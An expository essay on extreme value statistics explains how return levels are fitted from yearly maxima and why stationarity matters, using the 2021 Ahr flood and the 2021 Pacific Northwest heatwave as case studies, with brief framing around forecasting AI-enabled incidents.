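# Estimating the largest AI-enabled incident of the coming decades from yearly maxima

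## How a return level is computed from yearly maxima

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values of a random quantity, such as the highest flood or the costliest insurance claim. Its main practical use is extrapolation. Engineers have to build for events larger than any on record, and the theory lets them estimate from a few decades of measurements how large events might get over a much longer period. Dutch dike designers, for example, work with the flood level exceeded on average once in 10,000 years (Rootzén and Katz, 2013, *Design Life Level*).

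An analyst could in principle run the same calculation on AI-enabled incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or materially helped people to cause it. The analyst would take the worst incident of each year, fit a curve to these yearly maxima, and read off the worst incident to expect over the next twenty or fifty years. The calculation would produce an answer, but the answer would be meaningful only if whatever produces the incidents keeps behaving as it did during the years on record. The steps of the calculation show where this assumption enters and how much the result depends on it.

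### From a record to a distribution

Suppose a weather station has measured rainfall every day for sixty years. The analyst keeps the measurement from the wettest day of each calendar year and sets aside the nearly 22,000 others. The sixty remaining values are the yearly maxima, also called annual or block maxima.

Using only yearly maxima leaves out almost all of the data, but modeling every day instead would require a very accurate estimate of the daily probabilities. If F(x) is the probability that one day's rain stays at or below x, and the days are independent, then the whole year stays at or below x with probability F(x)^365. Gilleland (2023), in *Extreme-Value Analysis*, points out that nobody knows F exactly and that raising it to this power magnifies any small error. For example, if the true daily probability is 0.9998 and the analyst estimates 0.9999, the analyst will expect 3.6%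 of years to go above x, about half the true figure of 7%.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the largest of many independent events that all follow one probability distribution. This maximum tends to increase with the number of events, so statisticians shift and rescale it to see whether its distribution approaches a definite shape. If it does, that shape belongs to a three-parameter family called the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual events. The GEV does for maxima roughly what the bell curve does for averages. *Extreme Values*, by Smith and Weissman, traces the theorem to Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett, who stated it in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko, who derived it more rigorously in 1943.

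The largest event of a decade is also the largest of its ten yearly maxima. So if a distribution describes maxima over long periods, the largest of several draws from it must follow a distribution of the same form, with only the centre and spread changed. Only GEV distributions have this property, which is intuitively why no other family qualifies.

The theorem requires many events in each year, independence between them, and one distribution for all of them. The independence condition can be relaxed somewhat. Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series*, work with series such as daily financial returns, where large values come in clusters. A GEV limit still holds for such series if the dependence fades fast enough with distance in time, but a clustered record carries only as much information as a shorter record of independent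 events. The theorem also applies only if the rescaled maxima settle into a definite shape, and for some distributions they never do. Gilleland gives the example of the log-Pareto distribution, whose tail is too heavy for any rescaling to work. And since the theorem concerns a limit, while a real year contains a finite number of events, the GEV is always an approximation in practice.

The formula gives the probability that the largest event of a year is at most x:

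G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The location parameter μ sets where ordinary yearly maxima lie, and the scale parameter σ sets how much they vary from year to year. The shape parameter ξ sets how fast large events become rare. The formula holds wherever the square bracket is positive, and for ξ = 0 it becomes exp{ −exp[−(x − μ)/σ] }. Software usually fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the values of μ, σ and ξ under which the recorded maxima would have been most probable.

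The sign of ξ determines how likely very large events are. If ξ is negative, event sizes have a ceiling at μ − σ/ξ. Temperature records usually give negative values, but the ceiling is an estimate, and the 2021 heatwave in western North America exceeded one such estimate. If ξ is zero (the Gumbel type), there is no ceiling, but far out in the tail, each fixed increase in size divides the chance of a larger event by the same factor. If ξ is positive (the Fréchet type), the chance falls by a fixed factor only with each doubling of the size. This tail is called heavy, and a single event can make up a large share of the total. Smith and Weissman describe 393 large insurance claims made by a multinational oil company over fifteen years. The largest made up 26% of the total cost and was almost three times the size of the next.

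### Reading off the return level

The T-year return level is the size that the largest event of a year exceeds with probability 1/T. Setting G(x) equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives

x_T = μ + (σ/ξ) × { [−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

or, when ξ = 0, x_T = μ − σ × ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)].

For illustration, let μ = 100 and σ = 30, in whatever unit measures the harm. For the 50-year level, −ln(0.98) is 0.0202. With ξ = 0, the level is 100 + 30 × 3.90, or about 217. With ξ = 0.2, it is 100 + 150 × 1.18, or about 277, and with ξ = 0.5, it is 100 + 60 × 6.04, or about 462. With ξ = −0.2, it is about 181, and the distribution has an upper limit of 250.

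The curves look very similar in an ordinary year, which makes ξ hard to estimate. The median yearly maximum is 111 with ξ = 0, 111 with ξ = 0.2 and 112 with ξ = 0.5. The half of all years that fall below the median provide almost no evidence about which curve is right. That evidence comes from the few largest years, and the 50-year level can more than double depending on the value of ξ inferred from them.

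### Why a return level is not a bound

The phrase "50-year flood" suggests a flood that a town can expect to be spared for fifty years. The arithmetic is less kind. Each year has a 98% chance of staying below the 50-year level, so all fifty years stay below it with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times, which is 36%. The chance that at least one year exceeds the level is therefore about 64%. In general, the chance that some year out of N exceeds the T-year level is

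1 − (1 − 1/T)^N

and when N equals T this comes out near 63% for any long period. Rootzén and Katz call a risk of that size "completely unacceptable" where an exceedance means catastrophe.

The return level also doesn't limit how far a yearly maximum can exceed it. A year whose maximum exceeds the 50-year level has an even chance of exceeding the 100-year level too. In the invented example, the 100-year level is 238 if ξ = 0 and 638 if ξ = 0.5.

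Rootzén and Katz propose that engineers instead state how long the structure will be in use and what probability they will accept that the worst event in that period exceeds the design. The design life level is the size that has exactly that probability of being exceeded during the period. As long as conditions stay constant, it is a return level for a much larger T. For a 5% chance over fifty years, the yearly chance has to be about 0.1%, which makes it the 975-year level. For a 1% chance, it is the 4,975-year level. The table applies this to the invented example.

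| Shape parameter ξ | 50-year level (64% chance of exceedance in 50 years) | 975-year level (5% chance) | 4,975-year level (1% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 181 | 212 | 223 |
| 0 | 217 | 306 | 355 |
| 0.2 | 277 | 544 | 773 |
| 0.5 | 462 | 1,913 | 4,272 |

With a negative ξ, accepting less risk raises the level only slightly, because the level is already near the distribution's upper limit. With ξ = 0.5, going from a 64% risk to a 1% risk means preparing for something nine times as large. Anyone who wants a figure that the worst event of the next fifty years will probably stay under needs the right-hand side of the table, where an error in ξ changes the result most.

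### Fitting every large event

Yearly maxima treat some years strangely. A year with two disasters contributes only the larger one, and a quiet year contributes its biggest trifle. The threshold method (also called peaks over threshold) keeps every event above some chosen size u and ignores the calendar. A companion theorem covers this case: for a high enough u, the sizes of the events above it follow approximately a generalized Pareto distribution,

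P(X greater than x, given X greater than u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ_u]^(−1/ξ)

with the same ξ as the GEV and a scale of σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ). If λ events a year exceed u on average, the T-year return level is u + (σ_u/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]. In the invented example, put the threshold at 100. One event a year then exceeds it on average, and for ξ = 0.5 the 50-year level comes out at 464, against 462 from the yearly maxima.

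Fitting all days above a threshold can estimate ξ more precisely than fitting yearly maxima. Gilleland fitted both models to daily precipitation at Fort Collins, Colorado. Yearly maxima gave ξ = 0.17 with a standard error of 0.09. Values from slightly below zero to about 0.36 were within two standard errors, so it remained unclear whether the tail was heavy. All days above a threshold gave ξ = 0.21 with a standard error of 0.04. Part of this improvement is illusory because wet days come in runs and the fit counted them as independent, so Gilleland later merges each run into a single event. The threshold must also be high enough to exclude ordinary events that have little to do with the extremes, but low enough to leave enough events to fit.

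Researchers who study wars and terrorist attacks usually describe a heavy tail by its tail exponent α, where the probability of an event larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). The shape parameter ξ equals 1/α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If ξ = 0.5, then α = 2 and events twice as large are a quarter as frequent. If ξ = 0.2, then α = 5 and events twice as large are 1/32 as frequent. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, so the average of past losses never settles, however long the record grows. Some publications instead quote the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so the reader has to subtract one before comparing.

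### How many years a stable fit needs

ξ is the hardest of the three parameters to estimate. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) reports GEV fits to yearly snow maxima at many weather stations, where the median standard error of ξ was 4.7 times that of μ and 7 times that of σ. The researchers dropped about 6.7% of the stations because their estimates of ξ had an absolute value of 0.5 or more, which they considered unstable or unrealistic. That is reasonable for snow, but values in that range may be real for losses that people cause, and the same filter would then remove the most important cases.

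The most direct test of how record length affects return level estimates is Patel and Schneider's *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*. They simulated the weather of a planet covered entirely by ocean, with an unchanging climate, and pooled locations that the planet's symmetry makes equivalent. This gave them nearly 13,000 years of daily rain and temperature, enough to establish the true return levels with little doubt. They then cut the record into short pieces, fitted a GEV to each, and compared the resulting return levels with the true ones.

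At the latitude Patel and Schneider examined most closely, the typical fit to a ten-year piece put the rainfall level too low for every return period beyond about ten years. Taking the median of many such fits did not help, because they shared the same bias. Estimates from shorter pieces also varied more. The middle half of the estimates for the 1,000-year rainfall spanned 28.6 millimetres with ten-year pieces, 12.8 with thirty-year pieces and 6.8 with hundred-year pieces. Patel and Schneider conclude that the bias mostly disappears once the pieces are somewhere between 30 and 50 years long, depending on the variable and the place.

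The direction of the error depends on the tail. Where ξ is negative, a short record seldom comes near the ceiling, so the fit places the ceiling too low. Where ξ is positive, short records tend to exaggerate the tail somewhat, and in a second, more realistic climate model, ten years of very uneven tropical rain could make the tail look absurdly heavy. The figure of 30 to 50 years applies only to the average over many records. An analyst normally has a single record, and an estimate from even fifty years of data could still miss the true level by 20% either way. Maximum likelihood estimation of ξ also broke down when the true value was above 0.5, so the rule does not cover the heaviest tails.

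Even when a fitted return level is right on average, new years can exceed it more often than its return period implies. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, generated 5,000 artificial records of fifty yearly maxima each from a known GEV with ξ = −0.25. They fitted each record by maximum likelihood and calculated how often a new year would exceed the fitted levels. New years exceeded the "50-year" levels 1.38 times as often as they should have, and the "200-year" levels 2.24 times as often, so the latter were really 89-year levels. The records met the theory's assumptions, so the error comes from treating the best-fitting parameters as if they were the true ones. Records that gave too low a level added more exceedances than records that gave too high a level removed.

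Jewson and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the prediction over all plausible parameter values, weighted by how well each fits the record. Their best version was nearly exact with 100 maxima but noticeably worse with 25. With 25, simpler two-parameter distributions sometimes predicted the next extreme better than the GEV did, even though the artificial data came from a GEV. A short record may not contain enough data to estimate the GEV's three parameters.

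Another difficulty is that a single year may contain too few events for the theorem's approximation to be accurate, and adding more years to the record does not fix this. *How long should a block be?* (2026) illustrates this with the normal distribution. Its maxima converge slowly to a GEV with ξ = 0, so for blocks of moderate length the best-fitting ξ may be quite different from 0 even though the curve matches the data well. A good fit to the recorded maxima is therefore weak evidence about the tail beyond them.

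Paciorek and Cooley (2025) saw the practical effect in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*. They simulated 10,560 years of United States weather with a machine-learning emulator and compared fitted levels with levels counted directly from the simulation. Yearly maxima worked well for temperature. For rain, they gave 1,000-year and 10,000-year levels that were far too high, while the threshold method, applied to the 499 largest days at each location, was about right. Patel and Schneider had found that the two methods agreed closely on rain at one latitude of their ocean planet. The results may differ because storms and seasons in the United States are varied. If only some weeks of the year can produce an extreme, each yearly maximum is drawn from far fewer than 365 relevant events.

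Analysts who ignore gaps in the record will also tend to underestimate the extremes. *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* (2025) describes a test in which researchers deleted half of the daily values at random from fifty simulated years. Some years lost their true maximum and a smaller value took its place, which lowered the fitted location parameter and therefore the return levels.

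### Stationarity and three ways it can fail

All of these results come from settings in which the researchers held the underlying process fixed or assumed it was fixed. Stationarity is the assumption that the probability distribution of events stays the same from the start of the record to the end of the horizon. The method relies on it to treat a maximum from sixty years ago and one from last year as draws from the same GEV, and to apply the same 1/T to every future year. Without it, the formula for the chance of an exceedance over N years no longer holds. Where a trend is visible, modellers can let the parameters change with time, as *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) does for sea levels on the United States coast, but a return level then refers to the conditions of one stated year.

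Stationarity can fail because exposure grows and there are more events per year, even though individual events are no worse than before. For example, more people live on the flood plain, or more users send more queries to a system. If the number of events doubles, the new 50-year level is roughly the old 100-year level. In the invented example, the 50-year level rises from 217 to 238 with ξ = 0, and from 462 to 637 with ξ = 0.5. With ten times as many events, it rises to 286 and 1,375 respectively. This is the easiest failure to handle, because an analyst can often count the activity and model the number of events separately from their size. Gilleland does this for hurricanes, using the state of the El Niño cycle as a covariate (a measured quantity on which a parameter depends). The expected number of hurricanes falls by about 22% with each step up in the El Niño index.

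It can also fail because the events grow larger. If every event doubles in size, μ, σ and all return levels double too, and the change soon shows in the yearly maxima. A change in the shape parameter ξ could go undetected in the record for many years. If ξ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while μ and σ stay the same, the 50-year level rises from 277 to 462, but the median yearly maximum rises by less than one unit.

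Finally, a new kind of event can appear, with its own distribution. Paciorek and Cooley discuss a mild form of this problem in rainfall. If tropical cyclones cause the worst floods but most yearly maxima come from thunderstorms, a fit to all the maxima mainly describes thunderstorms. Their remedy is a threshold high enough to leave only the dangerous type in the sample. That works when the dangerous type has already occurred many times, as it had in their 10,560 simulated years, but not for a process that became possible only after the record ended. An event type with a 1% chance each year from now on has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in the next fifty years, but estimates of μ, σ and ξ from the old maxima would not reflect it, however long the record.

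## River floods and the dispute over stationarity

Engineers have long used yearly maxima to estimate flood risk, and hydrologists have argued at length about whether the process behind those maxima stays the same over time. Early designers took the highest flood on record and added a margin, without knowing how much risk remained. In 1941 the statistician Emil Gumbel fitted yearly flood peaks with the ξ = 0 distribution, now called the Gumbel distribution, and expressed the results as return periods. Designers could then choose an acceptable risk and size the structure to match.

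The Netherlands took this approach unusually far. In February 1953 a North Sea storm surge reached 3.85 metres above the national reference level at Hook of Holland, broke the Dutch dikes and killed 1,836 people. The government's Delta Committee, advised by the mathematician David van Dantzig, weighed the cost of higher dikes against the losses they would prevent. It chose a design level of 5 metres at Hook of Holland, which it expected the sea to exceed once in 10,000 years. The tide measurements went back about seventy years, so the committee extrapolated to a period more than a hundred times as long as its record. Since 2017 Dutch law has instead set a permitted yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of dike.

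### The Ahr flood of July 2021

The Ahr is a small river that runs 86 kilometres from the Eifel hills in western Germany to the Rhine. *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (2023), an article in the district yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler, gives the official 100-year flow at the Altenahr gauge before the flood as 241 cubic metres per second. The highest flow the gauge had recorded until then was 236, in June 2016.

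In July 2021 the river Ahr in Germany destroyed its gauge before the water peaked, so there is no direct measurement of the peak flow. CEDIM's *Hochwasser Mitteleuropa, Juli 2021* (2021), an early report from a disaster research centre, gave a rough estimate of 500 cubic metres per second. Researchers later used high-water marks to estimate a peak of 1,000 to 1,200, more than four times the 100-year flow. The flood killed 134 people in the valley.

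The official figure used only continuous measurements, which began in the 1940s. It therefore left out large floods in 1804 and 1910, although people had marked their heights on houses along the river. Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, calculated how much difference including older floods would have made. They fitted a GEV to the 74 yearly maxima from 1946 to 2019, then added five older floods whose flows other researchers had reconstructed from flood marks and old river cross-sections. The largest of these were the floods of 1804, at about 1,090 (between 850 and 1,440), and 1910, at about 500.

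Vorogushyn and colleagues filled the unmeasured years between the historical floods with values drawn at random from the measured years, keeping only values too small for anyone to have recorded as a historic flood. They also started the series some years before 1804, because a series that begins with its largest flood exaggerates how often such floods come. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times, varying the size of the historical floods within their margins of error. The table compares the results, with flows in cubic metres per second. The researchers used 1,090 for both the 1804 and 2021 peaks.

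| | Gauge record only | With historical floods (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter ξ | 0.06 | 0.26 (about 0.1 to 0.4) |
| 100-year flow | 227 | 315 (269 to 365) |
| 1,000-year flow | 322 | 609 (465 to 795) |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | 8,663 years (2,645 to 58,731) |

Nearly all of the change comes from ξ. The flows in the first column imply a location parameter μ of about 73 and a scale parameter σ of about 29. Keeping both fixed and raising ξ from 0.06 to 0.26 cuts the return period of the 2021 flood from over 100 million years to about 7,000. The median yearly flood barely changes, from 83 to 84. The gauge-only curve matched the measured floods very well, so an analyst checking the fit in 2019 would have found nothing wrong with it.

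Even the second fit is hard to believe. If a flood of this size came once in 8,663 years on average, the chance of two or more in the 218 years from 1804 to 2021 would be about 1 in 3,200. At the lower end of the range, 2,645 years, it would still be about 1 in 300. These odds overstate the misfit somewhat, since the period begins and ends with a great flood and researchers chose the river because of the 2021 flood. But a Leipzig University team led by Christoph Zielhofer found deposits from 2021, 1910 and 1804 in the flood plain's sediments, along with traces of an earlier flood that nobody had identified. Zielhofer told idw, a German science news service, that such floods are "not the exception but the rule" in the valley on a scale of centuries to millennia.

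Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the record mixes two kinds of flood. Most yearly maxima on the Ahr come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910, 2016 and 2021 all came in summer. If rare summer weather produces the dangerous floods, a single GEV understates them, just as a fit dominated by thunderstorms understates tropical cyclones. Fitting each type separately would correct this, but it requires enough floods of each type.

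A flood about as large had already happened in 1804, so the official estimate could fail without any change in the river. It failed because it was based on a short record that happened to contain no flood of the dangerous size. Extending the record further back helped, but Vorogushyn and colleagues point out that doing so relies even more on stationarity, because the climate and the catchment of 1804 may have differed from today's. An analyst of AI-enabled incidents could not extend the record this way, because there are no older AI systems whose incidents could be added.

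### The dispute

Hydrologists were already arguing over stationarity when the Ahr flooded. Water engineers learn the assumption in training and rely on it in practice. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that climate change is so large that planners should no longer assume stationarity by default.

Demetris Koutsoyiannis and Alberto Montanari objected in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2015) that this misuses the word. They argue that only models can be stationary or nonstationary, while rivers are always changing. A stationary model can still describe a great deal of change. Suppose that a river's flow is the sum of a slowly moving level and random fluctuations around it. The model is nonstationary if the level follows a known function of time. If nobody can predict how the level will drift, the modeller should treat the drift as random too,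 and the model can remain stationary, with a wider spread of possible floods. The choice of model therefore depends on whether anyone can predict the change in deterministic terms, and they think that usually nobody can.

They would keep the model stationary even where the cause of a past change is clear. If a town has paved over part of the catchment, for example, the analyst can adjust the old flows to what they would have been with the paving in place and fit an ordinary distribution to the adjusted record.

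Their case is strongest against trends inferred from short records. If nothing changes over fifty years of yearly maxima in the invented example from the previous section (μ = 100, σ = 30, ξ = 0), a straight line fitted to them by least squares will still have some slope, with a standard error of about 0.38 a year. About one such record in three will show a rise or fall steeper than that. Extending one of these steeper lines over the next fifty years would shift the typical flood up or down by 19 or more. The problem is worse for real rivers, because wet years and dry years tend to cluster, sometimes for decades, and a record that begins in a dry spell and ends in a wet one appears to have a trend. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards*, therefore warn that assuming nonstationarity needlessly can make predictions worse.

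Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby made the same point about design in *Stationarity is undead* (2015). Engineers who build a trend into a design assume that it will continue for the whole life of the structure. They need a physical reason to expect that, because without one the extra parameters mainly add uncertainty. *Untenable nonstationarity* (Serinaldi, 2018) also objects to the many studies that test flow records for trends and treat a significant result as proof of nonstationarity.

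Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, accept that persistence can be mistaken for a trend, but argue that the opposite mistake deserves as much attention. If floods in the same invented example really were growing by 0.4 a year, the typical flood would grow by 20 over the next fifty years, yet the usual significance test on fifty yearly maxima would miss the trend about four times out of five. A planner who waits for the record to show a change will therefore usually wait too long. Basic thermodynamics also gives reason to expect a different water cycle, because a warmer atmosphere can hold more water. This reason does not depend on flow records, so it applies even while noise in the records hides the change. Milly and colleagues ask whether planners should ignore this uncertainty just because it is hard to quantify.

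They also explain why they treat climate change as a special case. Hydrologists have long adjusted their models for dams, drainage and growing towns, and they can check those adjustments against other catchments that went through the same changes. They can't check a forecast of how global warming will affect floods in this way, because they have no other planet to compare with Earth.

By 2015 the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Milly and colleagues conceded that climate models remain uncertain and insufficiently tested for this purpose, that nobody should estimate a trend from flow records alone, and that a successor to stationarity had yet to be found. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari had allowed that, without credible predictions, planners should assume stationarity with "larger uncertainty". Milly and colleagues replied that if future floods will vary more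 than past ones did, the distribution has changed, which is nonstationarity by definition. This is a fair point if Koutsoyiannis and Montanari meant that variability will grow. But they may have meant that floods always varied more than a short record shows, as they did on the Ahr, which would not contradict stationarity.

The remaining dispute is over how to handle a change that scientists have good reason to expect but can't predict in detail. Widening the uncertainty range of a stationary model allows for surprises in both directions. But when the direction is known, as it broadly is for heavy rain in a warmer climate, widening alone ignores that information and leaves the central estimate too low. Milly and colleagues have the better case on this point, though their critics are more convincing wherever the only evidence for a trend is the record itself. Neither side would accept a forecast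 of AI-enabled incidents that simply extended the line through a few yearly maxima. Such a forecast would need outside knowledge of what drives the incidents, such as growth in the use of AI systems.

### Fitting a distribution that changes

The standard way to put such knowledge into the model is to let the GEV's parameters depend on a covariate. If c_t is the value of the covariate in year t, the simplest version is

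μ_t = μ_0 + μ_1 × c_t

with σ and ξ held fixed. The analyst estimates μ_0, μ_1, σ and ξ together by maximum likelihood, comparing each recorded maximum with the curve for its own year. The scale σ can vary in the same way. Analysts usually keep ξ constant, since most records barely contain enough data to estimate a single value of it.

The simplest covariate is the calendar year, but using it amounts to extending a straight line, so all the objections above apply. A physical quantity such as global temperature is easier to defend because it provides a reason for the change and climate models can project it. The forecast then depends on that projection and on the assumption that the relationship found in the record still holds at temperatures outside the recorded range.

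For heavy rain, a natural choice is to scale μ and σ together. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. If the largest rainfalls grow in proportion, one degree of warming multiplies both parameters by 1.07. In the invented example with ξ = 0, this raises the 50-year level from 217 to 232, and a structure built for the old level then protects only against the 31-year event.

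Once the distribution differs from year to year, a return level describes only one year's conditions, but Rootzén and Katz's design life level still covers the whole life of a structure. If G_t(x) is the probability that year t stays at or below x, the level for a life of N years and an accepted risk p is the x that solves

G_1(x) × G_2(x) × … × G_N(x) = 1 − p

If the years are independent, the left side is the chance that every year stays at or below x. When all the years have the same distribution, this is the calculation from the previous section, which gave 306 for fifty years, a 5% risk and ξ = 0. If μ instead rises by 0.4 a year, the answer is 317. The slow trend at the centre of the dispute therefore raises the design level by less than 4%, and it would probably be undetectable in fifty years of data.

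Changes in the tail matter far more. Suppose that μ and σ stay the same while ξ climbs steadily from 0.2 in the first year to 0.5 in the fiftieth. The 5% level is then about 1,100, double the 544 for a constant ξ of 0.2. About half of the total risk falls in the last ten years, the part of the period furthest from any data. Rootzén and Katz also define a "minimax" version, which limits the chance of an exceedance in the riskiest single year. It suits cases like this one, where the average yearly risk can be tolerable even though the risk in the last decade is dangerously high.

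The equation is hard to apply because every G_t in it describes a future year, so the analyst has to get the future path of μ, σ and ξ from somewhere other than the record. For floods, climate models can offer some guidance on μ and σ but much less on ξ, which matters most in these examples.

### What official agencies do

American engineers take their design rainfall from Atlas 14, a set of national tables and maps from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Atlas 14 assumes stationarity. Its planned replacement, Atlas 15, drops that assumption and will have two volumes. The first will estimate present-day rainfall from historical measurements, allowing for trends in them. The second will extend those estimates to 2100 by multiplying them by factors from climate models. The tables will go up to the 1,000-year level, which is the rainfall with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded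 in a year.

NOAA published a pilot of Atlas 15 for Montana in September 2024. In spring 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of the second volume, and work on the climate projections stopped for months, according to officials who spoke to the Daily Herald. Slides prepared for NOAA (Smith, 2025) described a full release with only one volume, limited to the present day. In August 2025 the Association of State Floodplain Managers reported that NOAA had confirmed both volumes (*After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*). In *Good news for engineers* (2025), an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, the geologist Dan Walker welcomed the news as a move away from "doing everything based on historical observations".

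NOAA had planned to release preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states at the beginning of 2026, but in May its *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) gave September 2026 as the expected date, with peer review to follow. The same office was still finishing another volume of the stationary Atlas 14, for six eastern states and Washington, D.C. Atlas 14 remains the national standard until NOAA publishes the final version of its successor.

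NOAA asks reviewers of the preliminary estimates which levels of global warming they would use from the second volume, in steps from 1.5 to 5°C. This makes temperature the covariate. The atlas would show how much heavier the rain becomes at a given level of warming, and engineers would have to judge when, or whether, the world will reach it. NOAA also asks whether reviewers would like estimates tied to particular emission scenarios, which would leave engineers less to judge.

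Past extremes must be recorded correctly before anyone can fit a trend to them, and the progress report describes how often they are not. A weather station in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, measured 11.10 inches of rain on 16 September 1999, during Hurricane Floyd, but someone entered it in the archive as 1.10. NOAA staff found the original handwritten form and corrected the value. They have also been searching for other large events that are missing because a gauge failed, a station had closed or nobody digitised the paper record. A single error or gap like this can remove the most informative observation in the series.

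Besides the 100-year flood, German states map an "extreme" flood for emergency planning, but they define it differently, from the 200-year flood in Brandenburg to roughly the 1,000-year flood in Baden-Württemberg. On the Ahr it was simply 1.26 times the 100-year flow. The resulting map showed relatively little danger to the built-up parts of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the 134 people who died had lived. Vorogushyn and colleagues want all states to use something close to the 1,000-year flood and to include historical floods in the estimate. They also support a planned revision of the German technical guidelines that would have analysts separate floods by type and check every record for signs of change.

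They do not expect better statistics to be enough. Estimated from the gauge record alone, even the 10,000-year flow at Altenahr is only about 430, well under half the July 2021 peak. So they recommend that flood maps also show the area under water in the largest reliably documented flood or in a realistic worst case, whatever return period the fitted curve gives it. The worst case would be built from assumptions such as a displaced storm or bridges blocked by debris. Their simulation of the 1804 flood on the modern valley floor came closer to the flooding of July 2021 than either the official map or their own 1,000-year estimate.

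## The 2021 heatwave in western North America

The GEV that hydrologists fitted to the Ahr gauge record had no upper limit, so the 2021 flood had a tiny but nonzero probability. GEVs fitted to temperature maxima typically have a negative ξ and therefore an upper limit, and any day hotter than that limit has a probability of exactly zero. In late June 2021, temperatures in many places in Oregon, Washington and British Columbia exceeded the fitted limit.

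The village of Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6°C on 29 June, a Canadian record, and a wildfire swept through it the next day. Only about half of the region's households had air conditioning. The main early analysis came from World Weather Attribution, a research network that estimates, soon after extreme events, how climate change affected them. The published version, *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022), cites estimates of 619 excess deaths in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon.

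### Limits fitted to the earlier years

On 30 June, Kelowna, British Columbia, reached 44.6°C, more than 5°C above the second-highest yearly maximum in a series that starts in 1984. Smith and Weissman fitted a GEV to the 37 maxima from 1984 to 2020 and estimated ξ at −0.42, with a standard error of 0.10. The fitted distribution has an upper limit of 39.8°C. If μ and σ stay at their fitted values, 44.6°C is possible only if ξ is above about −0.19, which is more than two standard errors from the estimate.

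Kelowna has warmed along with the rest of the world, so Smith and Weissman next let μ depend on global temperature. This raised the limit for 2021 to 41.6°C. Using the average summer temperature of the surrounding region instead raised it to 44.5°C, just below the temperature Kelowna reached. But the regional average for summer 2021 includes the heatwave itself, and nobody could have known that average in 2020.

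Philip and colleagues studied a larger area that contains Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They averaged the temperature over the area each day and took the hottest day of each year. A GEV whose location parameter rose with global temperature fitted the years up to 2020 very well. Its upper limit was 35.5 ± 1.3°C. The highest value before 2021 was 34.0°C. In 2021 the area reached 39.7°C, which exceeded the limit by more than three times the margin of error.

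### Whether to include 2021 in the fit

World Weather Attribution normally leaves the event under study out of the fit, but here that produced a distribution under which the event was impossible. Philip and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives. First, they still left out 2021 but rejected any GEV with an upper limit below 39.7°C. This moved ξ from about −0.4 to −0.2 and gave a return period of at least 10,000 years, but the fit to the earlier years was noticeably worse. Then they included 2021 as an ordinary data point and got a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower bound of 100 years. They found none of the three approaches fully satisfying, but used the last for their published estimate.

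The choice matters because an extreme last value is usually the reason researchers study a record like this one. Miralles and Davison (2023) explain in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution* that treating the last year like any other makes such events look too common. For example, a 1,000-year event at the end of an 84-year record looks like one that occurs about once in 84 years. Leaving the last year out makes such events look too rare, because the remaining years are the ones in which nothing alarming happened.

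Miralles and Davison correct for this by modelling the decision to start the study. Suppose that researchers act in the first year whose maximum exceeds some alarm level η. Let f be the probability density of a yearly maximum, F(η) the probability that it stays at or below η, and x_1 to x_n the recorded maxima. The analyst then chooses the parameters that maximise

[f(x_1)/F(η)] × … × [f(x_(n−1))/F(η)] × f(x_n)/[1 − F(η)]

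The analysis treats each earlier year's value as already known to lie below η and the last year's as already known to lie above it, so the timing of the alarm no longer counts as evidence that such events are common. Since nobody writes down η in advance, the analyst has to guess it and check how much the answer changes under other plausible values.

The table compares estimates for the regional average with Miralles and Davison's estimates for Portland airport, where the temperature reached 46.7°C. Their Portland data run from 1938 to 2021. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

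| Treatment of 2021 | Return period, regional average | Return period, Portland airport |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Infinite | Infinite |
| Left out, but the limit must exceed the 2021 value | At least 10,000 years | Not calculated |
| Included as an ordinary year | 1,000 years (over 100) | 736 years (147 to 5,744) |
| Included, with the alarm level modelled | Not calculated | 1,830 years (183 to 16,987) |

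Modelling the alarm level more than doubles the Portland estimate, but the change is small compared with the width of either interval. In simulations where the true return period was 1,000 years, Miralles and Davison found that estimates could easily range from 250 to 4,000 years. They advise against giving a return period for the event that prompted a study. Anyone who must give one should model the alarm level and state the uncertainty.

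Philip and colleagues studied this part of the continent because of the heat, but drew the boundaries of their study area according to population and terrain. That removes some of the bias from choosing a place where the event was most extreme, but none of the bias from choosing the moment.

### Competing explanations

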